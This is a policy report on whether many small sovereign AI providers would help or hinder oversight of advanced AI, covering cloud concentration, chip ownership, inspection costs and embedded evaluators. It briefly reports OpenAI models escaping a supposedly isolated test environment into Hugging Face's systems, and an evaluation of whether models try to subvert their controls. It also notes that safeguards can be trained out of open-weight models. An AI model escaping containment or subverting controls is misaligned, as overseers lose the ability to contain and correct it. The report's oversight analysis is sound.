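# Would many smaller sovereign AI providers make advanced AI easier or harder to oversee?

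## What are sovereign AI providers, and what does overseeing them involve?

A sovereign AI provider is a company or public body that supplies artificial intelligence (AI) from within one country or region, and that the government there intends to keep under its control. Many governments now pay for such providers because most of the technology is in the United States and China. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of national projects from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, puts 90 percent of the computing power for the most capable models in those two countries.

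Suppose the hospitals and ministries in one country all use a model from a single developer in California. A health official who wants to know how the developer tested it has only one company to ask, but that company answers to another government. Now suppose the hospitals and ministries buy from thirty domestic companies instead. A domestic court can order any of them to open its records, but there are thirty sets of records to check, and some of the companies may be running the same Californian model, or a Chinese one, under a local name.

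Oversight is the ability of public authorities and independent evaluators to know about advanced AI systems, test them, watch their use and stop them. How well the country with thirty companies can oversee them depends a good deal on what kind of companies they are.

### Four kinds of provider

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what the model produces from a given input. Training sets these numbers. A developer that keeps the file to itself and sells access has a closed model, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. A developer that publishes the file has an open-weight model. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) explains that anyone with enough chips can run such a model, inspect it and train it further without the developer's help. Fully open-source AI also includes the training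 data and the code. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out, about models with a use in hacking, that the developer cannot recall published copies and that users can train the safeguards out of them.

Open weights let a country have an AI provider without training a model. Some providers train their own models, including Switzerland's Apertus and A.X K1, which a South Korean consortium led by SK Telecom trained from scratch in about 73 days and then published.

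It is much cheaper to take an open-weight model and fine-tune it, or train it further, on local material. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* reports that Singapore's SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, has used Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, as its base. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned a domestic model, Apertus, to translate confidential documents. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that the fine-tuned model translates them better than one of Meta's Llama models.

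A provider can also host somebody else's open-weight model without modifying it. The Chinese firm Zhipu AI markets packages of Chinese models and hardware that foreign governments install on their own premises. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, names Malaysia, Kenya and Saudi Arabia among the countries that can host AI locally this way. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic hosting costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, including the fine-tuning, staff and legal powers that make it useful. Training a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability of the time, costs billions.

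The remaining kind of provider resells a closed foreign model from a domestic data centre. In September 2025, the German software company SAP (2025) announced a service that would bring OpenAI's models to Germany's public sector in 2026. The service was to run on Delos Cloud, which runs on Microsoft's Azure. A buyer of such a service gets local storage and some adaptation to local needs but not the weights, and Meinhardt and colleagues point out that it cannot inspect or modify the underlying system.

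| What the provider does | Who made the base model | Who can alter the model | Who can end the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains its own model | The provider | The provider, and anyone else if it publishes the weights | The provider, though published copies stay in circulation |
| Adapts an open-weight model | Usually a foreign developer | The provider | The provider, for its own users only |
| Hosts an open-weight model unchanged | Usually a foreign developer | The provider, if it chooses to | The provider, for its own users only |
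| Resells a closed model | A foreign developer | The foreign developer | The provider or the foreign developer |

Real companies mix these lines of business. The French company Mistral trains models, publishes the weights of many of them, and is building data centres.

### The layers beneath a service

When a nurse types a question into a hospital's AI assistant, the application sends it to a host, the organisation that runs the model for users. The host passes the question to a base model, which may be fine-tuned. The model runs on specialised chips in a data centre that the host may own or rent. Each of these layers can come from a different company in a different country.

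Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, describe which countries dominate each part of the AI supply chain. American companies design the leading chips, Taiwan makes them, South Korea supplies memory, and the Netherlands and Japan build the chip-making equipment. The largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers, are American. Frontier models are trained in the United States and China. Only applications come from a broad range of countries, and Tanner and colleagues expect most states to have room to act there.

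So a provider often relies on other countries for some layers of its AI, even when other layers are domestic. SK Telecom's consortium didn't rely on a foreign developer for its model, but trained it on chips from the American company Nvidia. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) describes a planned supercomputer in India that combines Emirati money and American chips with Indian rules on where the data must stay.

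The data centre layer alone allows several degrees of control. In the mildest version of a "sovereign cloud" that Meinhardt and colleagues describe, Microsoft or Google owns and runs everything, while the customer gets software controls over where its data goes and may hold the encryption keys. S3NS, majority-owned by the French group Thales, runs a cloud in France on Google's technology. It aims to put a European operator and European law between American authorities and the data. Defence and intelligence agencies buy clouds with no connection to the supplier's global network.

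A supervisor (a public authority whose job includes some oversight tasks) can learn rather little from location alone. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) warns that a law can require a company to store data inside the country and still leave a foreign firm managing it. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) makes a related distinction between legal sovereignty (formal control over ownership, jurisdiction and access) and operational sovereignty (the practical ability to see what a system is doing and to act on it).

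How to add the layers up is less settled. Singh and Sengupta treat sovereignty as a matter of degree and score it as a weighted sum:

S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N

Here D, C, M and N stand for control over data, computing, models and norms (the fit with local languages and values), each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights w add up to 1. Strength in data and computing together also raises the score for models. With equal weights, a country with full control of data, computing and norms scores at least 0.75 even if it has no control over its models. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* has a stricter rule, under which weakness at any layer limits control over every layer above it. The weighted sum may suit a finance ministry dividing a budget, but the stricter rule seems more accurate for oversight, at least on the question of who can cut off a service. If a hospital's AI assistant runs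 on a closed foreign model and its supplier loses access to that model, the hospital loses the whole assistant, even in a country that scores 0.75.

### Strong sovereignty, weak sovereignty and "AI agency"

In *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, Frazier (2025) wrote that a country has strong AI sovereignty when it gets all its data, computing power, talent and energy from domestic sources. Under weak AI sovereignty, trusted allies may control part of that supply. He wrote that many nations had been content with the weak form, relying on Nvidia's chips or open models from China, but he expected them to move gradually towards the strong form.

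Tanner and colleagues think almost no country can achieve this, and most governments do not appear to be trying. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a workshop that Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment held in June 2026, suggests "AI agency" as a better name for what these governments want, meaning the ability to carry out choices in line with national interests. In practice, that means securing access to foreign models and chips while building enough at home to cope if that access fails. Belli (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, proposes a similar idea, "agency under constraint". His test is whether a state can still switch providers, impose conditions on them and adapt what they sell.

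Oversight requires, among other things, the power to impose conditions on a provider, but a state that has this power might not use it for oversight. According to the Stanford memo, arguments about sovereignty in middle powers and emerging economies are mainly about dependence and market concentration, and seldom about large cross-border dangers such as AI-driven cyberattacks.

### The five tasks of oversight

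Oversight breaks down into five tasks. The example of registration below comes from CSET, and the other examples from Woodward and Rogoyski.

- Knowing who runs what. China has a registration regime for algorithms.
- Testing before release. In July 2026 the British and American governments' testing bodies published a joint assessment of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, four days before the deadline that Moonshot had set for releasing the weights.
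- Watching use. In September 2025 the American developer Anthropic detected a group, which it linked to the Chinese state, using its coding agent to attack about thirty organisations.
- Learning of incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got out of a test environment that the company believed to be isolated, and had reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face.
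- Stopping a model. In June 2026 the American government demanded export licences for Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic switched them off worldwide.

Public authorities did only part of this work. Anthropic caught the misuse of its own product, and the public knows of the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI disclosed it. Monitoring how a model is used falls first to the organisation that runs it, because that organisation handles users' requests. This may be the developer if the model is closed, but for an open-weight model it is the host, which may have had no part in making the model and may know little about it.

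### Three choices that change the answer

The question of whether many sovereign providers would make AI easier to oversee does not specify whether the thirty companies would replace the Californian developer or operate alongside it. Replacing it would give the country thirty nearby suppliers instead of one distant one, while adding to it would leave the supervisor with all its existing work plus thirty more companies to oversee. Current purchasing suggests that the new companies would be additions. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that the companies selling sovereign AI expect governments to buy from the global firms and also build at home, and the strategy in the Stanford memo combines the same two approaches.

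The capability of the thirty companies' models also matters. A supervisor has less to fear from a model that translates cantonal paperwork than from one that can break into a company network. CNAS finds that all the sovereign models trained from scratch lag far behind the frontier, and Woodward and Rogoyski explain why such models tend to lag. Better algorithms alone halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a determined state can always build a model as good as last year's best, but by then the leading developers have moved on.

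A provider that trains nothing can be closer to the frontier than one that trains its own model, because it can host the best published weights. In the joint assessment of July 2026, Kimi K3 got on average to step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the leading American models, with their safeguards off, reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. Kimi K3 was clearly weaker, but any host with enough chips could soon offer it, and it could already take over a weakly defended network from start to finish.

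What oversight involves also depends on who is doing it. A German authority can inspect a data centre in Germany, but if the model running there is closed and American, the US government has legal power over its developer. A Brazilian authority has no direct power over the data centre's operator or the developer, though an attack launched with the model may well hit Brazil. For independent evaluators, access to the model matters more than location. They can download an open-weight model from any country and test it without permission, but they need the developer's consent to test a closed one beyond what an ordinary customer could do. Neither kind of access shows them who is using the model, or for what.

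## How independent are the smaller providers that exist today?

Thirty domestic AI companies are not thirty independent suppliers if they all rely on the same clouds, chips and base models. Providers share some of these inputs more than others. Researchers have catalogued hundreds of data centre projects outside the United States, for example, but one American company, Nvidia, is the main designer of their AI chips.

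### The cloud market

An AI provider with no data centre has to rent processing power, storage and software tools from a cloud company. Meinhardt and colleagues found that local alternatives to the big American AI companies usually still rely on American chips or cloud infrastructure.

Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimates what businesses worldwide spend on cloud services. Its *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) puts the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 61 percent in the third quarter of 2023, 62 percent a year later and 63 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Synergy's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026) puts it at 63 percent again in the second quarter of 2026. For the third quarter of 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives Synergy's figures as 26 percent for Amazon, 19 for Microsoft and 16 for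 Google, a total of 61 percent.

That last fall may be partly due to rounding. Synergy's rounded figures for the third quarter of 2025 add up to 62 percent, although it gave the total as 63. Synergy also gives a higher figure of 67 percent for the second quarter of 2026, but that figure covers only public cloud, not the private clouds that suppliers host for customers.

The three largest companies have held a steady share of the cloud market for three years, while the market grew from $68 billion to $168 billion a quarter. On these figures, quarterly spending with all the other cloud companies rose from about $27 billion to about $66 billion. That growth left plenty of room for new suppliers, and some have grown very fast, but few of the large ones come from the countries that are worried about dependence. Haranas lists 21 companies with about 1 percent of the market or more. Twenty are American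 or Chinese, and the other is Germany's SAP, whose planned service for the German public sector runs OpenAI's models on Microsoft's technology.

The new companies on the list are also American. SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI in 2026, has 3 percent, and Anthropic has 2 percent. CoreWeave, also at 2 percent, is the largest of the "neoclouds", young companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Below them are a great many small cloud companies. Synergy Research Group reported in 2025 that some had grown quickly but that the group as a whole was steadily losing share. A few may still outgrow the rest. Britain's Nscale, for example, was among the fastest-growing second-tier companies in the second quarter of 2026. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, told Haranas that many of the newcomers would struggle to make a profit and that he expected consolidation.

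The market for basic computing and storage looks more concentrated in Europe than the world figures suggest, although a provider with a small share of the world market could still have a large share of a national one. In the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area combined, Microsoft and Amazon each had 30 to 40 percent of the market in 2024, and Google was third with 5 to 10 percent, according to the *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority.

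### How often customers switch

Concentration would matter less if customers could easily leave. One of Belli's proposed tests of "agency" was whether a state can still change providers. But the CMA found that less than 1 percent of cloud customers switch in a year. Large customers are more likely to use several clouds at once, but even they spend most of their money with one.

The CMA found both commercial and technical barriers to switching cloud providers. Cloud companies charge "egress fees" when a customer moves data out, and these affect small customers and those with a lot of stored data most. Rival clouds also build similar services in different ways, so a customer that moves has to adapt its software and find staff who know the new system. Many customers told the CMA that moving wasn't worth the expense and effort. The CMA also looked at data on cloud companies' capacity, revenue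 and new customers, and concluded that Microsoft and Amazon would probably keep their lead.

These findings are about cloud services in general, and AI may be somewhat different. The CMA treated the rental of AI chips as a separate business with few customers, mostly AI developers. A company that hosts an open-weight model can copy the file to another cloud, which is probably easier than moving a bank's records. But if it has built its service on Microsoft's or Amazon's own tools, it has the same difficulties switching as other cloud customers.

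The CMA's investigators wanted the regulator to consider giving Microsoft and Amazon "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would have allowed it to impose binding rules. In March 2026 the CMA's board opted instead for commitments from the two companies. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), they offered to drop egress fees for British customers who switch, for at least 180 days, and to lower them for customers who use several clouds. They also offered to sell direct connections between their data centres and those of rivals. Tech Policy Press notes that the commitments are not binding. The board wrote that their effect on customers' choice "remains to be seen" and promised to review progress after six months.

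The board did open a formal investigation into Microsoft's business software. Microsoft charges Amazon and Google much more for some key products than it charges its own cloud customers, which makes the same software more expensive to use on their clouds. In October 2026 the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) set out a plan to give that software business strategic market status, and a final decision is due by 13 February 2027. A designation would let the CMA address the pricing, but it would not apply to Amazon.

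Governments are also customers and could switch suppliers. Microsoft and Amazon appear to be the largest cloud suppliers to the British public sector. According to Tech Policy Press, smaller cloud companies consistently described public procurement as a barrier, and some said public bodies had not put contracts out to fair tender.

### Where the chips are, and who controls them

Estimates of how AI computing power divides among countries differ enormously, mostly because researchers have measured different things.

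In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins searched the websites and customer menus of six large cloud companies, three American and three Chinese, in October 2023. They listed 187 "cloud regions", clusters of linked data centres that a customer can choose to run software in, and noted which of five Nvidia chips each region offered. They found at least one of the chips in 101 regions across 30 countries. Of these 101, China had 27, the United States had 22 and the other countries had 52. Most countries had no cloud region of any kind.

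The most powerful chips were spread less evenly than the regions themselves. Only nine regions offered the H100, the most powerful chip for training at the time. Eight were in the United States and one was in the Netherlands. Thirteen of the 30 countries had nothing newer than a chip from 2017, which is more useful for running models than for training them. Lehdonvirta and colleagues call such countries the "Compute South".

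The census also treated a region with a handful of chips the same as a region with thousands, because cloud companies keep their chip counts secret. The experts Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed generally thought American regions had more chips of any given type, so the real distribution is probably more lopsided than the census shows.

Oxford researchers have since repeated the exercise with three European cloud companies added. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found AI chips in 132 regions across 33 countries, with 26 of those regions in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. They also found that only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had data centres on their own soil run by a domestic company. The researchers cautioned that the census leaves out smaller local cloud companies, which may provide a meaningful amount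 of domestic computing power.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that, measured by performance, the United States hosted about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing power in March 2025, and China about 15 percent. CSET gives the same percentages but writes that the United States "controls" its 75 percent. If CSET took its numbers from this dataset, the word "controls" goes further than the data allow. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* warns that a machine's location does not show who owns it or who can use it, since an American company, for example, can own a data centre in France.

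The best recent estimate of who owns the world's AI computing power comes from the research group Epoch AI, which tracks purchases of AI chips and converts them to H100 equivalents. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. For most of that period, Nvidia was telling governments that every country needed its own AI. Many of them did build, but the five American companies built faster. Epoch's data do not cover every owner, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* adds that most frontier developers use chips that belong to somebody else, so the data do not show who uses the chips.

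A data centre's operator may matter more for oversight than the owner of its chips, because the operator can keep records and cut off a customer. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses public information on 775 existing or planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. It records each operator's nationality and uses the size of the investment as a rough proxy for computing power. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but those projects made up 48 percent of the investment. Among projects that reportedly involved AI, the American share of investment was 56 percent.

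Richardson and colleagues were unable to identify the operators of more than half of the projects, which account for 36 percent of the investment. Among the rest, American companies operated projects with about three quarters of the investment. The true share could be lower, since large firms like Amazon announce their projects and small local operators might not. Chinese projects are also hard to find in public sources, and the data end in 2024.

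| What the researchers measured | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud regions with AI chips, October 2023 (Lehdonvirta and colleagues) | 22% | 27% | 51% |
| Cloud regions with AI chips, newer census (ITPro) | 20% | 17% | 64% |
| Supercomputer performance by location, March 2025 (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*) | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Ownership of AI computing power, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | At least 71%, held by five companies | Within the remaining 29% | Within the remaining 29% |
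| Investment in data centres outside the United States, by operator, to 2024 (Richardson and colleagues) | 48% | 5% | 11%, plus 36% with no known operator |

The two censuses give every site equal weight, which makes data centres look widely spread among countries. All the measures that account for size show a large American lead. So a government can often get a data centre on its own soil, but it will have much more trouble getting a large one that no American company owns or operates.

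Richardson and colleagues explain that an operator's nationality has legal consequences because a state can claim jurisdiction over its own companies wherever they work, as well as over what happens on its territory. Both Poland and the United States can therefore claim jurisdiction over a data centre in Poland with an American operator. Which government gets its way depends on its powers of enforcement, on treaties and on how far the company cooperates. Both the United States and China have laws that can make their companies hand over data stored abroad.

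### National models

The supply of models looks more varied. Meinhardt and colleagues list companies that build models or tools for Brazilian, Nigerian, South Korean, Kazakh and Indonesian users, and governments have chosen some of the developers. Four of the better-known national efforts differ widely in how much of the model is domestic.

| Country | Model or programme | What the government has done | Where the model comes from | Foreign suppliers underneath |
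|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Sovereign AI Foundation Model project | Selected five teams and gave them money, computing power and data centre support | SK Telecom's consortium trained A.X K1 from scratch | Nvidia, for the chips |
| India | Sarvam | Chose the company to build the country's first indigenous foundation model | Sarvam trains its own models, mainly on Indian data | American cloud and chip companies, on which much of Indian AI relies |
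| France | Mistral | President Macron has called for a European preference in public purchasing | Mistral trains its own models | Nvidia, a partner in its data centres |
| Singapore | SEA-LION | Created the model family | Alibaba's Qwen has served as a base | American and Chinese cloud companies, and foreign makers of advanced chips |

In South Korea, India and France, a domestic company chooses the model's training data and can tell a supervisor how the training went. Switzerland also trains its own model, Apertus. Singapore's developers know what they added to Qwen, but rely on Alibaba's disclosures for the rest. All four programmes in the table still depend on foreign chips.

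Training a national model is less common than adapting an existing one. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that most companies that localise AI still adapt American open-weight models, while CSET reports that Chinese models hold nine of the top ten places for quality among open-source models. Both findings can be true, because companies may have built most of today's local models on American bases and may turn to Chinese ones for better quality. SEA-LION's use of Qwen is one example. But a move from American to Chinese bases would not by itself add many independent developers, and models with a common base may also share faults.

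The number of local models is therefore a poor guide to the number of independent ones. If ten of the thirty companies in the example have adapted the same base model, a supervisor has one original and ten sets of changes to examine. This would save work if the supervisor knew about the shared base and somebody with access to it had tested it properly. The companies' branding may not reveal the shared base. Meinhardt and colleagues found that when companies call a product sovereign, they mostly mean where it runs and under whose law, and much less often where its parts came from.

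The developers that do train models are also beginning to merge. Cohere, a Canadian company, has acquired Germany's Aleph Alpha and presents the combination as an alternative to the large American companies. A German ministry that uses Aleph Alpha now has a supplier with a Canadian parent. The merged company may well be stronger, and it may suit a government that mainly wants to avoid depending on the United States, but the merger leaves Europe with one fewer independent developer.

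### What "sovereign" products leave in place

Many governments buy sovereign AI from the same companies they are trying to depend on less. Meinhardt and colleagues, writing for Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reviewed what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell as sovereign AI, along with a selection of smaller companies' products. By June 2026 they had found Nvidia "AI factories", ready-made data centres for AI, in 25 countries, and 18 projects under OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme for governments. Sovereign AI reportedly brings Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14 percent of its revenue.

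| Product | What the buyer gains | What still depends on the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia AI factory | A data centre at home, often with the national telecoms company as operator | The chips, and the software written for them |
| American-run cloud with added controls | Local data storage, and in some cases sole possession of the encryption keys | Day-to-day operation, under a company subject to American law |
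| Cloud run by a local partner | A local operator that controls administrative access | The underlying technology |
| Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud | Staff who live in the EU, and separation from Amazon's other systems | Ownership, through Amazon's German subsidiaries |
| Disconnected cloud | Continued service if outside connections fail | The underlying technology |
| OpenAI for Countries | Local hosting and some adaptation to local needs | The model itself |

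A country with an AI factory depends on its hardware suppliers. Switching from Nvidia to a competitor such as AMD requires rewriting a lot of code, and the country also needs the American government to keep allowing chip sales. Kazakhstan waited a long time for its first supercomputer because of American export controls on Nvidia's chips.

Much of the cloud products' remaining dependence is legal. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, and to pay compensation if they disclose data in breach of European privacy law. Meinhardt and colleagues read these promises as an admission that the technical controls do not put customers out of reach of American authorities. A cloud run by a local partner, such as S3NS in France, gives better protection. It is probably also the most useful cloud arrangement for a domestic supervisor, who can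 order the local operator to produce its records. Amazon's European cloud is weaker in this respect because Amazon still operates it.

Meinhardt and colleagues note doubts about whether all disconnected clouds, which should be the most independent kind, are as isolated as their sellers suggest. Many European defence agencies may still be exposed to an American "kill switch" because their systems are so closely tied to American cloud companies.

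OpenAI's programme leaves the most control with the seller. The company argues that most countries cannot develop independent models and should aim for well-adapted access to OpenAI's models, which it sells. Buyers depend on OpenAI's business plans as well as its technology. For example, OpenAI decided on its own to shelve Stargate UK, a large data centre project that the British government had been counting on for its sovereign AI plans.

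Smaller companies offer more independence at some layers. The European Central Bank selected the French company OVHcloud as the sovereign cloud provider for its digital euro project. Germany's STACKIT, Thailand's SIAM.AI and Abu Dhabi's Core42 also sell regional alternatives to the American clouds. Their customers deal with a supplier under local or regional law, which few of the American products offer. Chips are still a problem. Sovereign Australia AI, which offers data centres, models and applications for the Australian market, runs on Nvidia's hardware. France's SiPearl, Japan's Rapidus and Mastiska in the United Arab Emirates are all trying to make or design chips at home, but Meinhardt and colleagues expect this to take a long time in countries with no history in the chip industry.

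Their review has two weaknesses. They counted only projects that companies had labelled as sovereign or sold under particular brand names, so the totals partly measure marketing. Stanford's institute has also received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one author is a consultant to Google. The main finding, that these products rearrange dependence more often than they remove it, is unlikely to help the sellers. The advice that governments should accept some dependence on American companies suits them better, although Tanner and colleagues reached a similar view of what most countries can achieve.

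### Which layers have many suppliers

The application layer has the widest range of providers, followed by the adaptation and hosting of open-weight models. A company can enter these businesses without training a model or owning a large data centre, and many have. Data centres are now spread over many countries, though much of the investment outside the United States is in facilities that American companies operate. A modest number of countries have developers that train models from scratch, and the most advanced models still come from the United States and China. Cloud services, ownership of AI chips and especially chip design are highly concentrated, and the figures for the last two or three years show no clear movement towards smaller national companies.

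The thirty companies in the example would therefore count as thirty separate suppliers for some purposes but far fewer for others. A supervisor that wants to know how a hospital's assistant handles patients' questions may have to ask each company separately. To learn what the base models can do, it might find only four or five developers to ask, most of them abroad. To cut off the computing power behind a dangerous service, it might have to deal with three cloud companies, all American.

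Even the full list of companies would leave out some deployments. People who run an open-weight model on their own hardware don't rent cloud computing and may not sell a service, so none of these market figures include them.

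## Why are a few large providers easier to inspect?

A supervisor has to do a certain amount of work for each company it inspects, however few customers the company has. This is the main reason to expect that a few large AI providers would be easier to oversee than many small ones. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) briefly report an argument from AI safety researchers that a small number of developers is easier to monitor. The paper gives no evidence for this argument and sets it against two drawbacks of concentration. A few very profitable developers can afford to build more powerful models sooner, and they may gain influence over the officials who regulate them.

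### What an inspection costs

Before inspecting a company, a supervisor has to negotiate access, learn how the company's systems work, and set up a secure place to test models that may be dangerous. It also needs people who can tell a good test from a misleading one. A company with 1 percent of the market may require nearly as much of this work as one with 20 percent.

Suppose a supervisor has enough staff to inspect three companies a year. If three companies each handle 20 percent of the country's AI use, those inspections cover 60 percent of it. If sixty companies each handle 1 percent, three inspections cover only 3 percent, and the supervisor would have to inspect all sixty companies to cover 60 percent.

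A simple formula gives the cost of covering a given share of use:

cost = F + c × (K / s)

Let F be the cost of having an inspectorate, with its trained staff, tests and secure computers, and c the extra cost of inspecting each company. If the supervisor wants to cover a share K of use and each company has a share s, the total cost is F + cK/s. Covering 60 percent of use costs F + 3c if each company has 20 percent, and F + 60c if each has 1 percent. The number of companies makes a great deal of difference if c is large, but little if c is tiny compared with F, as it might be when an inspection is mostly an automatic test.

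### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Several inspections in late 2026 give a rough idea of how large c can be. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or roughly half a person-year. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

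METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models.

Outsiders would have had trouble finding out how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. Anthropic said publicly in August that the speedup was considerable, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in the private version of the same document, which METR could read. There it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. Released models would not have given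 outsiders the answer either. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out.

The figure mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

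The public got METR's conclusions without much of the evidence behind them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact anything non-public and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to tell readers about the redactions, and these terms were better than some earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August document for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

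Anthropic has since expanded independent evaluators' access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic provides their equipment and workspace.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to match Anthropic on employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors for its pilot. NPR described the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than the pledge in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, also wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with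 OpenAI* that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six evaluators will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the project's publication terms.

| Inspection | What the evaluators can see | What the company can keep from the public |
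|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Internal data and staff, but without unrestricted access to systems or unreleased models | Anything non-public, though METR can report that redactions took place |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | Confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable; also employees' remarks that nobody has confirmed |
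| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models, some internal tests, and records of earlier test runs | Non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

The last restriction is serious because METR's work at Anthropic suggests that outsiders know least about unreleased models. Transluce can report its full findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the list of recipients includes no public authority.

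These projects give a rough estimate of the work that inspection would take in the invented markets. At the rate of METR's work on acceleration, inspecting three companies would take about one and a half person-years, and inspecting sixty would take about 32. Apollo Research's project comes to two person-years if all six people work full time, and at that rate three companies would take 6 person-years and sixty would take 120. None of these projects was a complete inspection. METR spent its half person-year mainly on one question about one company.

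Inspections also take money and staff time from the company being inspected. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work, and OpenAI is paying for Transluce's computing, devices and office space. Employees also have to sit for interviews. A developer with thousands of employees would hardly notice, but a national AI company with fifty might struggle to host six evaluators for four months. Vipra and Korinek similarly argue that much of the cost of complying with regulation is fixed, so large companies can bear it more easily, and heavy requirements can entrench them.

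Evaluators got access because the companies chose to grant it, each on its own terms. Having so few companies may have helped. Altman's pledge was a response to Anthropic's, and both companies linked their programmes to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Governments would find it harder to get sixty companies to sign such an agreement, and a small company might stay out unnoticed.

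### Compute providers as intermediaries

A supervisor could learn something about many AI companies without visiting any of them if it went to the compute providers, the companies that rent out chips and data centres. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose giving compute providers legal duties, rather as banks have to check their customers' identities and keep records of payments. They describe four roles:

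- As securers, compute providers protect models from theft, with physical security and network defences.
- As record keepers, they note which customers use how much computing power, so that investigators can trace a system after an incident.
- As verifiers, they check who their customers are and whether, for example, a developer has reported a large training run that the rules require it to report.
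- As enforcers, they limit or cut off computing power for customers who break the rules.

Compute providers already have much of the necessary information because they need it for billing. Heim and colleagues think that billing records and basic data on how the hardware is working could probably show the type of a customer's workload, such as training a large model or running a finished one for users, and how much computing power it has used.

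A compute provider cannot tell from the same data what a developer trained a model on, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. The provider would have to see the developer's code and data to know that. Heim and colleagues hope that further research on "confidential computing" will let developers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

So the records would help a supervisor find out who runs large models, and perhaps stop one. They would be much less useful for watching how people use a model. A cloud company might see that a customer's chips were answering requests all night, but not whether one of those requests was for help with a cyberattack.

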